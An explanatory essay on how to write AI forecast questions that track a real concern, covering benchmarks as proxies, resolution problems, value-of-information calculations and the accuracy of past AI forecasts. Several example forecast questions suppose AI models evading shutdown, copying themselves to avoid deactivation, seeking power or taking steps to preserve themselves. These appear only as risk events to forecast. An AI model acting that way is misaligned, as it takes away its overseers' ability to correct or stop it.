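# Choosing AI forecast questions that track what one cares about

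## Why can a correct forecast miss what the asker wanted to know?

A forecast states what someone expects to happen, usually as a probability or a number, and is later checked against events. Governments, companies and researchers use forecasts to follow how capable, useful and dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) systems are becoming. These concerns are too broad to forecast directly, since no event on a fixed date would show who had been right about "how dangerous". People therefore forecast something narrower, such as a test score or a company's revenue, and treat the answer as evidence about the broader concern, but even an accurate forecast can be poor evidence about it.

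The *target*, or quantity of interest, is the quantity or event that someone wants to know about. A *forecast question* is a question about the future, precise enough for someone to settle its answer by a stated date. Its *resolution criteria* are the written rules for judging which answer is correct, and its *resolution source* is the publication, dataset or person consulted to settle the answer. The question has *resolved* once the answer is settled. A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the target. For AI, the proxy is often a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

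Tournament organizers commonly score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The calculation uses only the probability and the resolved answer, not what the asker wanted to know.

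In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015) recalled a tournament question about whether French or Swiss medical teams investigating the death of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, would find evidence of the poison polonium. Some forecasters with strong views read this as "did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The investigators did find polonium, but it could have reached the body in several ways and did not show that Israel had killed him. Those forecasters lost points because they answered the broader question. An asker makes the opposite mistake by treating a "yes" on polonium as confirmation that Israel killed Arafat.

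### Rigor and relevance

Tetlock, who led the Good Judgment Project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question passes what forecasters call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the author meant. Relevant questions concern what worries policymakers, such as the stability of the Eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions, and they fail the test. One can ask instead about the yield on Spanish government bonds, which anyone can look up, but Tetlock concedes that one can learn little from the yield about whether the Eurozone will hold together.

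Warren Hatch, chief executive of Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts based on the project's research, gave a business example in the magazine Luckbox. A manager wants to know what market conditions will look like after the pandemic, which could mean interest rates, consumer spending, supply chains or the trends of one industry, over any period. A much easier question to answer is what the average US tariff rate on imports from China will be on January 31, 2022. It has a number and a date, and two people who looked up the answer would agree, but it leaves out nearly everything the manager had in mind. How useful the answer is depends on the manager's business. An importer of Chinese furniture would learn something about next year's costs, while the owner of a restaurant chain would learn almost nothing.

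Broad questions can be too vague. In *Forecasters*, a research agenda for the field, niplav (2024) points out that vague questions drive away forecasters, who do not want to spend time predicting the whims of whoever rules on the answer. Narrow questions can miss the point or encourage people to raise the measure without improving what it stands for. They can also be dull. In a tournament on lab-grown meat at the forecasting site Metaculus, niplav found perhaps five of the fourteen questions interesting to predict, and many drew fewer than 100 predictions.

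Tetlock thinks writing better questions can ease the trade-off and gain some of both qualities. His main proposal, which Good Judgment has adopted, is to ask a cluster of narrow questions that bear on the same broad one.

Early forecasting research nevertheless focused on accuracy. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament that made the Good Judgment Project well known, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The goal was to beat the accuracy of the crowd's unweighted average by 20 percent in the first year, rising to 50 percent in the fourth. Intelligence staff wrote the questions at first, and a team of political scientists at the project took over in the third year. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making*, the tournament included 500 questions and over a million forecasts.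 Researchers could use this data to study who forecasts well without knowing whether the questions were worth asking.

Tetlock's explanation is that researchers had a well-developed literature on measuring accuracy and nothing comparable on measuring the quality of questions. His tournaments had not rewarded anyone for writing good ones. He accepts the critics' comparison with the drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. A question's quality is also harder to measure than accuracy, which needs only a forecast and an answer. It depends on what people would come to believe about a target that may never resolve. One measure is the value of information (VOI), which is how much one expects the answer to change one's belief about the target. *CruxBench* (2026) applies this measure to questions written by AI models.

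### The measures that recur

A few measures appear often in AI forecast questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes five of the benchmarks in its review of a forecasting survey for 2025. The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, contains the latest update to the time horizon.

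| Measure | What it consists of | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 | 0 is the performance of the starting code, 1 that of human experts |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems in Python, from the code-sharing site GitHub | Share solved |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional-level hacking competitions | Share solved |
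| OSWorld | 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document | Share completed |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check | Share solved |
| METR time horizon | Largely software tasks, graded by how long they take skilled people | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results from many benchmarks, merged | Points on a single scale |

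The time horizon is easy to misread. A five-hour horizon means that a system succeeds about half the time at tasks that *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes as taking a human engineer about five hours. It does not mean that the system works for five hours on its own.

### From a concern to a resolved answer

Many AI forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up AI research. Faster research would bring both the benefits and the dangers of AI sooner, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that work on safety and human oversight may not keep up. To resolve a forecast about this speedup, someone has to choose an ability that represents it, find a metric for that ability, obtain a published value and decide how that value resolves the question.

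Information can be lost or changed at every step, usually for one of three reasons. The measure can be a weak proxy that changes too little when the target changes, or changes when the target doesn't. Reports can be late, incomplete or missing. A confounder, which is something other than the target that also affects the measure, can produce the same reading as a change in the target.

A forecast question first needs a clearly defined target. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing severe risks from its models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the version in effect since July 2026. To meet the definition, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained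 rate before AI contributed much to research. AI's automation of research must also plausibly explain the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The definition is careful, but it reduces the question of how much progress has accelerated to whether it has doubled at one company. Attributing the acceleration to AI also depends on how fast Anthropic would be progressing today without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

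A correct forecast can also miss because it covers only part of the ability the asker cares about. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, which is only part of that work. If coding takes 30 percent of a research project's time, an AI system that made coding instantaneous would speed up the project by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, however well it did on coding tests. Programs can often check the answers to software tasks, which makes software well suited to training AI systems by trial and reward. In an analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI cautions that faster progress in such fields may not extend to work that is harder to check.

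Asking researchers how much AI helps them may not solve the problem. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

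The AI Digest used RE-Bench in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed. METR built that benchmark to measure the automation of AI research, so it tracks this about as closely as any benchmark does. But Epoch AI notes that its tasks are "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

Turning performance into a metric loses more information. RE-Bench's problems have different natural units, so METR rescales each one so that the starting code scores 0 and the human baseline scores 1, then averages the scores. The highest possible score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53, depending on the problem. A system that reached the maximum on the three problems with the highest possible scores, and made no improvement on the other four, would average 0.98. A system that matched the human experts on all seven would score almost the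 same, though the two would be very different to work with.

Confounding is a problem here too, even when the metric is close to the target. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They relied on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises when models improve for any reason, and they guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to imply that AI speeds up progress by a factor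 of about 1.7. On those central figures, a forecast that the pace of progress would double would be correct, but an asker would be wrong to conclude from it that AI had doubled the pace.

A metric also depends on someone running the test and publishing the result. For one interim RE-Bench figure, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* used results for five of the seven problems, which its staff read off a graph by eye. The final answer also relied on five problems, attempted by a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that rival models would have scored higher if tested. Developers also influence which results are published, and Chan and colleagues expect them to share strong benchmark results willingly and to omit weak ones or report them selectively.

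Sometimes a company knows more than it publishes. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. A forecast question on whether Anthropic would report a doubling that month would have correctly resolved "no", even though the company's own estimate was almost at that threshold.

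METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) similarly discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. He thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included.

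A correct forecast can also miss what the asker wanted to know because of how the question is resolved. In a market version of the RE-Bench question, Mantic's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, the resolution source is AI Digest, and forecasters choose between ranges of scores. A result of 0.79 falls in one range and 0.80 in the next, though no researcher would see a difference. Any AI system counts if it works within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the humans in the comparison, so somebody has to decide what is realistic and what is unfair. Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024) closed on December 31, 2025, with resolution scheduled for the next day, so a score that a laboratory reached in December but published in February would probably be missed. A question is bad, according to a prompt for checking draft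 questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), if the event may well happen but the information appear only after the resolution date.

The answer to a question about a target like Anthropic's threshold can depend entirely on the resolution source. In a securities filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, read METR's findings that week and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. If a question had asked whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the answer would have been "yes" based on Cotra's judgment but "not yet" based on Anthropic's statement.

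## How much does the answer to a question say about the target?

A forecaster can calculate a question's VOI before anyone knows the answer. They compare what they believe about the target now with what they would believe after each possible answer, and weight each change by the probability of that answer. An answer that would overturn their view therefore adds little to the VOI if they consider it very unlikely.

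### The formula

Call the target U and the forecast question C, and suppose that both have yes-or-no answers. P(U) is the forecaster's current probability for the target, P(C) is their probability that the question resolves "yes", and P(U|C) is the probability they would give the target after a "yes". The Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that includes Tetlock, measures VOI as

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

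KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For a forecaster who moves from probability q to probability p, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result is in bits. It is zero if the forecaster's probability does not change, and it grows as the change gets larger. It is also the amount by which they expect the new probability to beat the old one on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

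The forecaster only has to supply P(U), P(C) and P(U|C). P(U|not C) follows from these, because the two beliefs they might end up with must average out to the belief they hold now:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Someone who gives the target a 10 percent chance and a "yes" on the question a 50 percent chance cannot consistently say that a "yes" would raise the target's chance to 30 percent. The "yes" cases alone would then contribute 15 percent (half of 30 percent), which is more than the 10 percent total.

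VOI equals the amount by which the forecaster expects their uncertainty to fall. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(U) = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U)), which is 1 bit at a probability of 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. Each KL term in the VOI formula equals an average surprise minus the entropy of the new belief. The surprise is −log₂ of the old probability of whatever happens, averaged using the new probabilities. The new beliefs, weighted by the probability of each answer, average out to the old one, so the surprise averages out to H(U). VOI is therefore H(U) minus the entropy the forecaster expects to have left after hearing the answer.

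Learning the answer to U itself would remove all of the forecaster's uncertainty, H(U), so no question can have a VOI higher than H(U). Dividing VOI by H(U) gives the "percent of maximum", the share of that uncertainty the forecaster expects the question to remove. This lets us compare people who start from very different beliefs. A forecaster who gives U a 10 percent chance has 0.469 bits of uncertainty, but one who gives it 0.1 percent has only 0.011 bits, so even a question that settled U would have a low VOI in bits for the second forecaster.

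### Three questions about one target

An imaginary forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a thousand people by 2040. The forecaster considers three questions that resolve at the end of 2028.

| Question | P(C) | Target after "yes" | Target after "no" | VOI | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will outside evaluators find that a leading AI model can evade shutdown? | 50% | 15% | 5% | 0.0209 bits | about 4.5% |
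| Will an AI system shut down a national power grid? | 2% | 60% | 9% | 0.0225 bits | about 4.8% |
| Will any model score above 90 percent on a popular coding benchmark? | 97% | 10.2% | 3.5% | 0.0014 bits | about 0.3% |

For the shutdown question, a "yes" is worth 0.15 × log₂(0.15/0.10) + 0.85 × log₂(0.85/0.90), or about 0.0177 bits. A "no" is worth about 0.0241 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so the VOI is their average, 0.0209 bits, and dividing by 0.469 gives about 4.5 percent.

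The power-grid question has nearly the same VOI, but almost all of it comes from the unlikely answer. In 98 cases out of 100, the grid stays up and the forecaster moves only from 10 to 9 percent. In the other two, the grid fails and the forecaster moves to 60 percent. The forecaster has then learned a great deal but is less certain than before, with 0.97 bits of entropy. This can happen because VOI equals the fall in uncertainty only on average over both answers.

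The benchmark question has the lowest VOI because the forecaster has already taken the likely answer into account. A "no" would cut their estimate by about two-thirds, but they give it only a 3 percent chance. Even if a "no" ruled out the disaster, the question would reach only about 1 percent of the maximum VOI. The forecast would probably look excellent, since 97 percent on a question that resolves "yes" earns a Brier score of 0.0009. A question writer can make a question about a fast-rising benchmark more informative by raising the threshold or setting an earlier date until good forecasters are unsure of the answer, but only if the benchmark score is related to the target.

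### Turning experts' ideas into questions

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether interviews with experts could produce questions with a higher VOI than the popular ones on forecasting sites. Their target was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which they defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments) for about an hour each.

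Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then brainstormed events that would raise it a lot. The events had to be at least 10 percent likely, and the default dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070. The interviewee chose the best event for each date and estimated the probability of extinction if that event happened. The resulting chain of events is a conditional tree. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

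Interviewees rarely had time to write resolution criteria, so a team at the institute wrote them. The writers tried to keep the original idea while making sure people could agree on the answer. They also changed thresholds and dropped conditions that made an answer too predictable. Many interviewees had suggested dramatic, unlikely events, and loosening the conditions made these more probable.

The team wrote 75 questions, and the ideas often changed as they were turned into questions. One expert imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives, for example by blacklisting them, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question sets precise thresholds for frozen bank accounts, lost votes, travel bans, blocked internet access and restrictions on housing or work. It leaves out the inadequate response, though a society that quickly corrected the problem would presumably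 be in much less danger than one that didn't.

Other ideas became questions about expert opinion. An expert proposed that small groups might gain the technology to make a virus capable of causing extinction. The writers asked whether, by 2030, enough members of an expert panel would expect such a pathogen to be possible, and cheap to produce, within 70 years. Thresholds also changed, as when an idea about AI independently buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year became a question that could resolve "yes" in several ways, including if products for such purchases earned $10 billion in revenue. The team never finished work on some ideas, including one that AI agents trained in ordinary ways would commonly take mild steps to gain power or preserve themselves.

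### Did the interviews produce better questions?

Eight superforecasters first rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers shortened the list using these ratings and those of colleagues who stood in for the experts. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Their final ratings covered 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. The table shows the five questions with the highest average score from each source.

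| Source | Question | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts see no noticeable reduction in the risk afterwards | 6.34% |
| Interviews | AI bars many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Interviews | Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% |
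| Interviews | Developers shut down an expensive AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.59% |
| Interviews | By 2030, experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 1.37% |
| Platforms | OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | 0.28% |
| Platforms | An AI passes a Turing test, set up for a well-known bet, before 2030 | 0.27% |
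| Platforms | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Platforms | Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% |
| Platforms | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

Among the questions for 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular platform questions. If the two kinds were equally informative, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2.5 percent of the time (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten platform questions. The Manifold question with the most traders, about AI movies, scored 0.00 percent.

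Uncertainty about the answer was not enough to make a question informative. The superforecasters gave machines a 53 percent chance of matching human intelligence before 2040, but a "yes" would hardly have changed their estimates of extinction risk on average. They gave a 6 percent chance of a "yes" to the question about a million deaths, but that answer would have multiplied their estimates by 23 on average.

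Both that average and the top score for 2030 combine the views of forecasters who disagreed a lot. One superforecaster saw a 0.5 percent chance of AI barring people from money, votes or travel on this scale, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The question scored 25 percent of the maximum for this person and averaged about 0.5 percent for the other seven. McCaslin and colleagues keep such outliers because one unusual person in a tiny sample may represent a real school of thought. They could not show that any one question in their main survey was better than any other.

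The comparison also gave the interview questions an advantage. Most of them had already been screened for high VOI, partly by the same eight people who gave the final ratings, while the researchers chose the platform questions for popularity. Platforms don't try to maximize VOI, and a similar screening of their hundreds of AI questions might have found better ones. The result is decent evidence that popularity is a poor guide to VOI, at least for these raters and this target, but weaker evidence that expert interviews are the best way to find good questions.

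Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk also rated random selections of the questions, with four to six people rating each. They ranked the platform question about machines matching human intelligence third out of 13, at 4.19 percent of the maximum. The question they rated highest, at 14.71 percent, was whether by 2070 there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and showed good signs of alignment, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. The superforecasters gave that question 0.37 percent. A question's VOI therefore depends on whose beliefs one wants to inform.

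The experts also expected to learn far more from the later questions than from those for 2030. The later questions averaged 5.9 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.63 percent for the 2030 questions. Someone who needs guidance this decade may have to accept questions that are much less informative.

### Questions that would settle a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. The institute measures this with the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much of a disagreement one expects the answer to remove. One first asks how much each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's probability if the other were right, and adds the two amounts. This is their disagreement now. Calculating it again for a "yes" and for a "no" gives

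VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement after "yes" + P(not C) × disagreement after "no"]

The two people may also disagree about P(C), so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. VOD is positive if they should expect to end up closer together and negative if they should expect to end up further apart.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an invented example of a question that scores close to the maximum. Alice puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1 percent and Bob at 40 percent. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so once they know, they will agree almost completely. The question of whether it will happen has 99.3 percent of the maximum VOD.

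Real disagreements proved harder to settle. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The target was an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks, participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The skeptics' median probability of a catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Some participants attributed their changes to news about AI policy, which was moving quickly at the time.

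The researchers and participants proposed about 250 cruxes. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to remove only 5.35 percent of the disagreement. The skeptic in that pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.2 percent, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9 percent. A "yes" would widen their gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake barely would. A "no" would narrow it to about 19 points. Their compromise probability of a "yes" was 22 percent, so narrowing was more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated an expected gap of 21.48 points by reducing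 the original gap by 5.35 percent, while a simple weighted average of the two outcomes gives about 21.7.

The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 did even less to reduce disagreement. It was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own estimate of the risk had halved. One concerned participant would lower their estimate from 30 to 15 percent on a "yes" but raise it to 33.8 percent on a "no", which seemed more likely. The skeptic in the same pair would not change their estimate either way. For this pair, the question's VOD was −10.33 percent, so they could expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

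The median member of either group would learn nothing about the target from the answers to some familiar questions, such as whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4 percent a year from 2023 to 2030, or whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release. Many participants thought growth of 4 percent could easily happen without AI, or saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe.

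The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to settle much of the disagreement, because they would already disagree less if such a question existed. Alice and Bob are an exception because their dispute depends on one event. In the real project, people also disagreed about what the events would mean. The institute did not measure how the cruxes overlapped, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement several answers together would have settled.

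### What the scores leave out

VOI is based on a forecaster's beliefs, which may be wrong. If someone wrongly thinks that a benchmark predicts disasters, a question about that benchmark will get a high VOI. Forecasters' accuracy over many decades is largely unknown, and McCaslin and colleagues know of little evidence on how well people make conditional forecasts. Participants in their study often contradicted themselves at first, so the survey prompted them to revise their answers. Estimates also changed between surveys. In less than a year, one superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and another's rose from 1 to 4.2 percent. Once the 2030 questions resolve, the researchers could check whether participants change their minds as they predicted, but this would not show whether they were right to do so.

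Quick ratings add more error. For the 2030 questions, the ratings from colleagues who stood in for the experts had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own ratings. As a check, the researchers also picked questions at random from the bottom half of the screening. One of these, the question about AI making purchases on its own, ranked second among the 2030 questions when the experts rated them. The screening may well have rejected better questions.

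The scores also do not show what causes what. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of new AI regulations. The rules might make a catastrophe less likely, but a government might pass them only because AI had become alarming. A forecaster could reasonably become more worried when they pass and still support them. This is no problem for someone tracking risk, since an answer can be good evidence without being a cause. But a policymaker who read the same forecast as an estimate of regulation's effect could draw the wrong conclusion.

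VOI also doesn't show whether an answer would raise or lower people's forecasts. One longer-range question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. The concerned group found it more informative than any of the questions for 2030. Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took the growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

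A similar dispute arose over "warning shots", harmful incidents that reveal a danger before a greater catastrophe. The experts in the interview study thought extinction would be about 1.9 times as likely if AI barred large numbers of people from money, voting or travel by 2030. Will Aldred, commenting on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, found this surprising. He accepted that a warning shot would probably mean AI was more dangerous than people had thought. But it could also lead governments and AI companies to take the risk more seriously, and he did not think it was obvious which effect would be larger.

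The reply made three points. First, only four to six experts had answered each question. Second, this kind of incident might not provoke a useful response, or might be especially hard to recover from. Third, in the adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same experts, the concerned group would have become less worried after AI incidents that killed growing numbers of people, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

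That last point holds for only one of the two versions of the question. A "yes" would have put the concerned group's median at 17 percent in the version that participants spent about an hour on, and at 37 percent in the version they answered in about ten minutes. A "no" would have put it at about 23 percent in both. The versions differed in wording and in time allowed, so it is hard to know which caused the difference, and with so few people it may have been noise.

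## Which kinds of AI question have forecasters answered well?

The AI Digest survey for 2025 provides the most detailed public record of how well people forecast AI over a single year. It covered benchmark scores, company revenue, risk ratings and public opinion.

AI Digest collected the forecasts between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, and had 421 respondents after filtering. They were volunteers, mostly recruited through X and a newsletter, and could skip any question. According to Epoch AI, 73 percent had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2030. Few other groups would have expected it so soon. Three-quarters gave it more than a 10 percent chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes.

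Partway through the survey, in December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had much higher reported scores than earlier models. People who answered in January therefore had information that wasn't available to those who answered in early December.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
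| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

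Epoch AI concludes that forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. This summary is fair, though it slightly overstates their accuracy on benchmarks. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the outcome was 66.3 percent, but it later corrected the outcome to 72.6 percent, which doubled the error to about 13 points.

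The scales also make benchmark errors look small. On Cybench, the median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points and the score rose by 47, so the expected change was 57 percent of the actual change. For the revenue forecast, which people remember as the big miss, the figure was 44 percent. A percentage score cannot go above 100, so a forecast of 62 percent could be at most 38 points too low, whereas revenue has no upper limit.

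The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. The median among people who responded before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3's reported score overtook it within weeks. The median among those who responded afterwards was about 10 points too high. The pooled median of 40 percent fell between the two, so a different mix of early and late respondents would have moved it. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put some of the same questions to a much smaller crowd. In February 2025, its 15 forecasters expected 65.7 percent on FrontierMath, about 25 points too high. Eight of the survey's forecasters expected combined revenue of $16.3 billion, almost the same underestimate as in the larger survey.

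### Intervals and risk ratings

Respondents could add an 80 percent interval, a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. Over many questions, about 80 percent of a well-calibrated forecaster's intervals should contain the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, 81 percent did. Only the revenue intervals clearly fell short, at 58 percent.

On each question, fewer than four in ten respondents gave a usable interval. Everyone who answered the same question faced the same outcome, so a single surprise could make many of them wrong. The 111 revenue intervals tested people's judgment on one event, and the whole table covers only seven events. The benchmarks aren't fully independent tests either, because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, according to Epoch AI.

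AI Digest also asked about the risk ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published system for tracking severe risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the model autonomy rating would do the same. They gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI lists all three questions as having resolved "yes". A fourth question, on persuasion, was given a 40 percent chance and never resolved, because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

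On those three answers, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying 50 percent every time. Most of the error comes from the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, whose answer is debatable. In May 2025, AI Digest expected to resolve it as ambiguous because OpenAI had changed how it tracked these risks. Without that question the average falls to 0.14, a respectable score, but two questions are too few to show much.

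### Why early and late timelines scored alike

Epoch AI compared respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group had a mean score of −0.014 and the second 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the survey's leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2. The difference between the groups is small and could easily be due to chance (p = .39).

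People with early timelines tended to forecast higher scores than the other group. This probably made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld, where scores came in above the median forecast, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where they came in below it.

Timelines also depend on what forecasters think benchmark scores mean. Two forecasters could both expect an AI system to score 40 percent on FrontierMath but disagree about whether it would be close to doing a researcher's job or just good at problems with short, checkable answers. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AI able to do a researcher's job is decades away.

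Later results are consistent with both views. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index. Someone with late timelines could have forecast the index well and also expected the models to fall short on these tasks.

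In the survey's 2025 results, respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner, so their scores gave little reason to prefer one group's date over the other's. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, which helped to create the survey, notes that the results would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030, because that was the respondents' median date and they were about right on benchmarks.

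### Other groups underestimated benchmarks

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 169 participants included superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. The experts and the superforecasters had both given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

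| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

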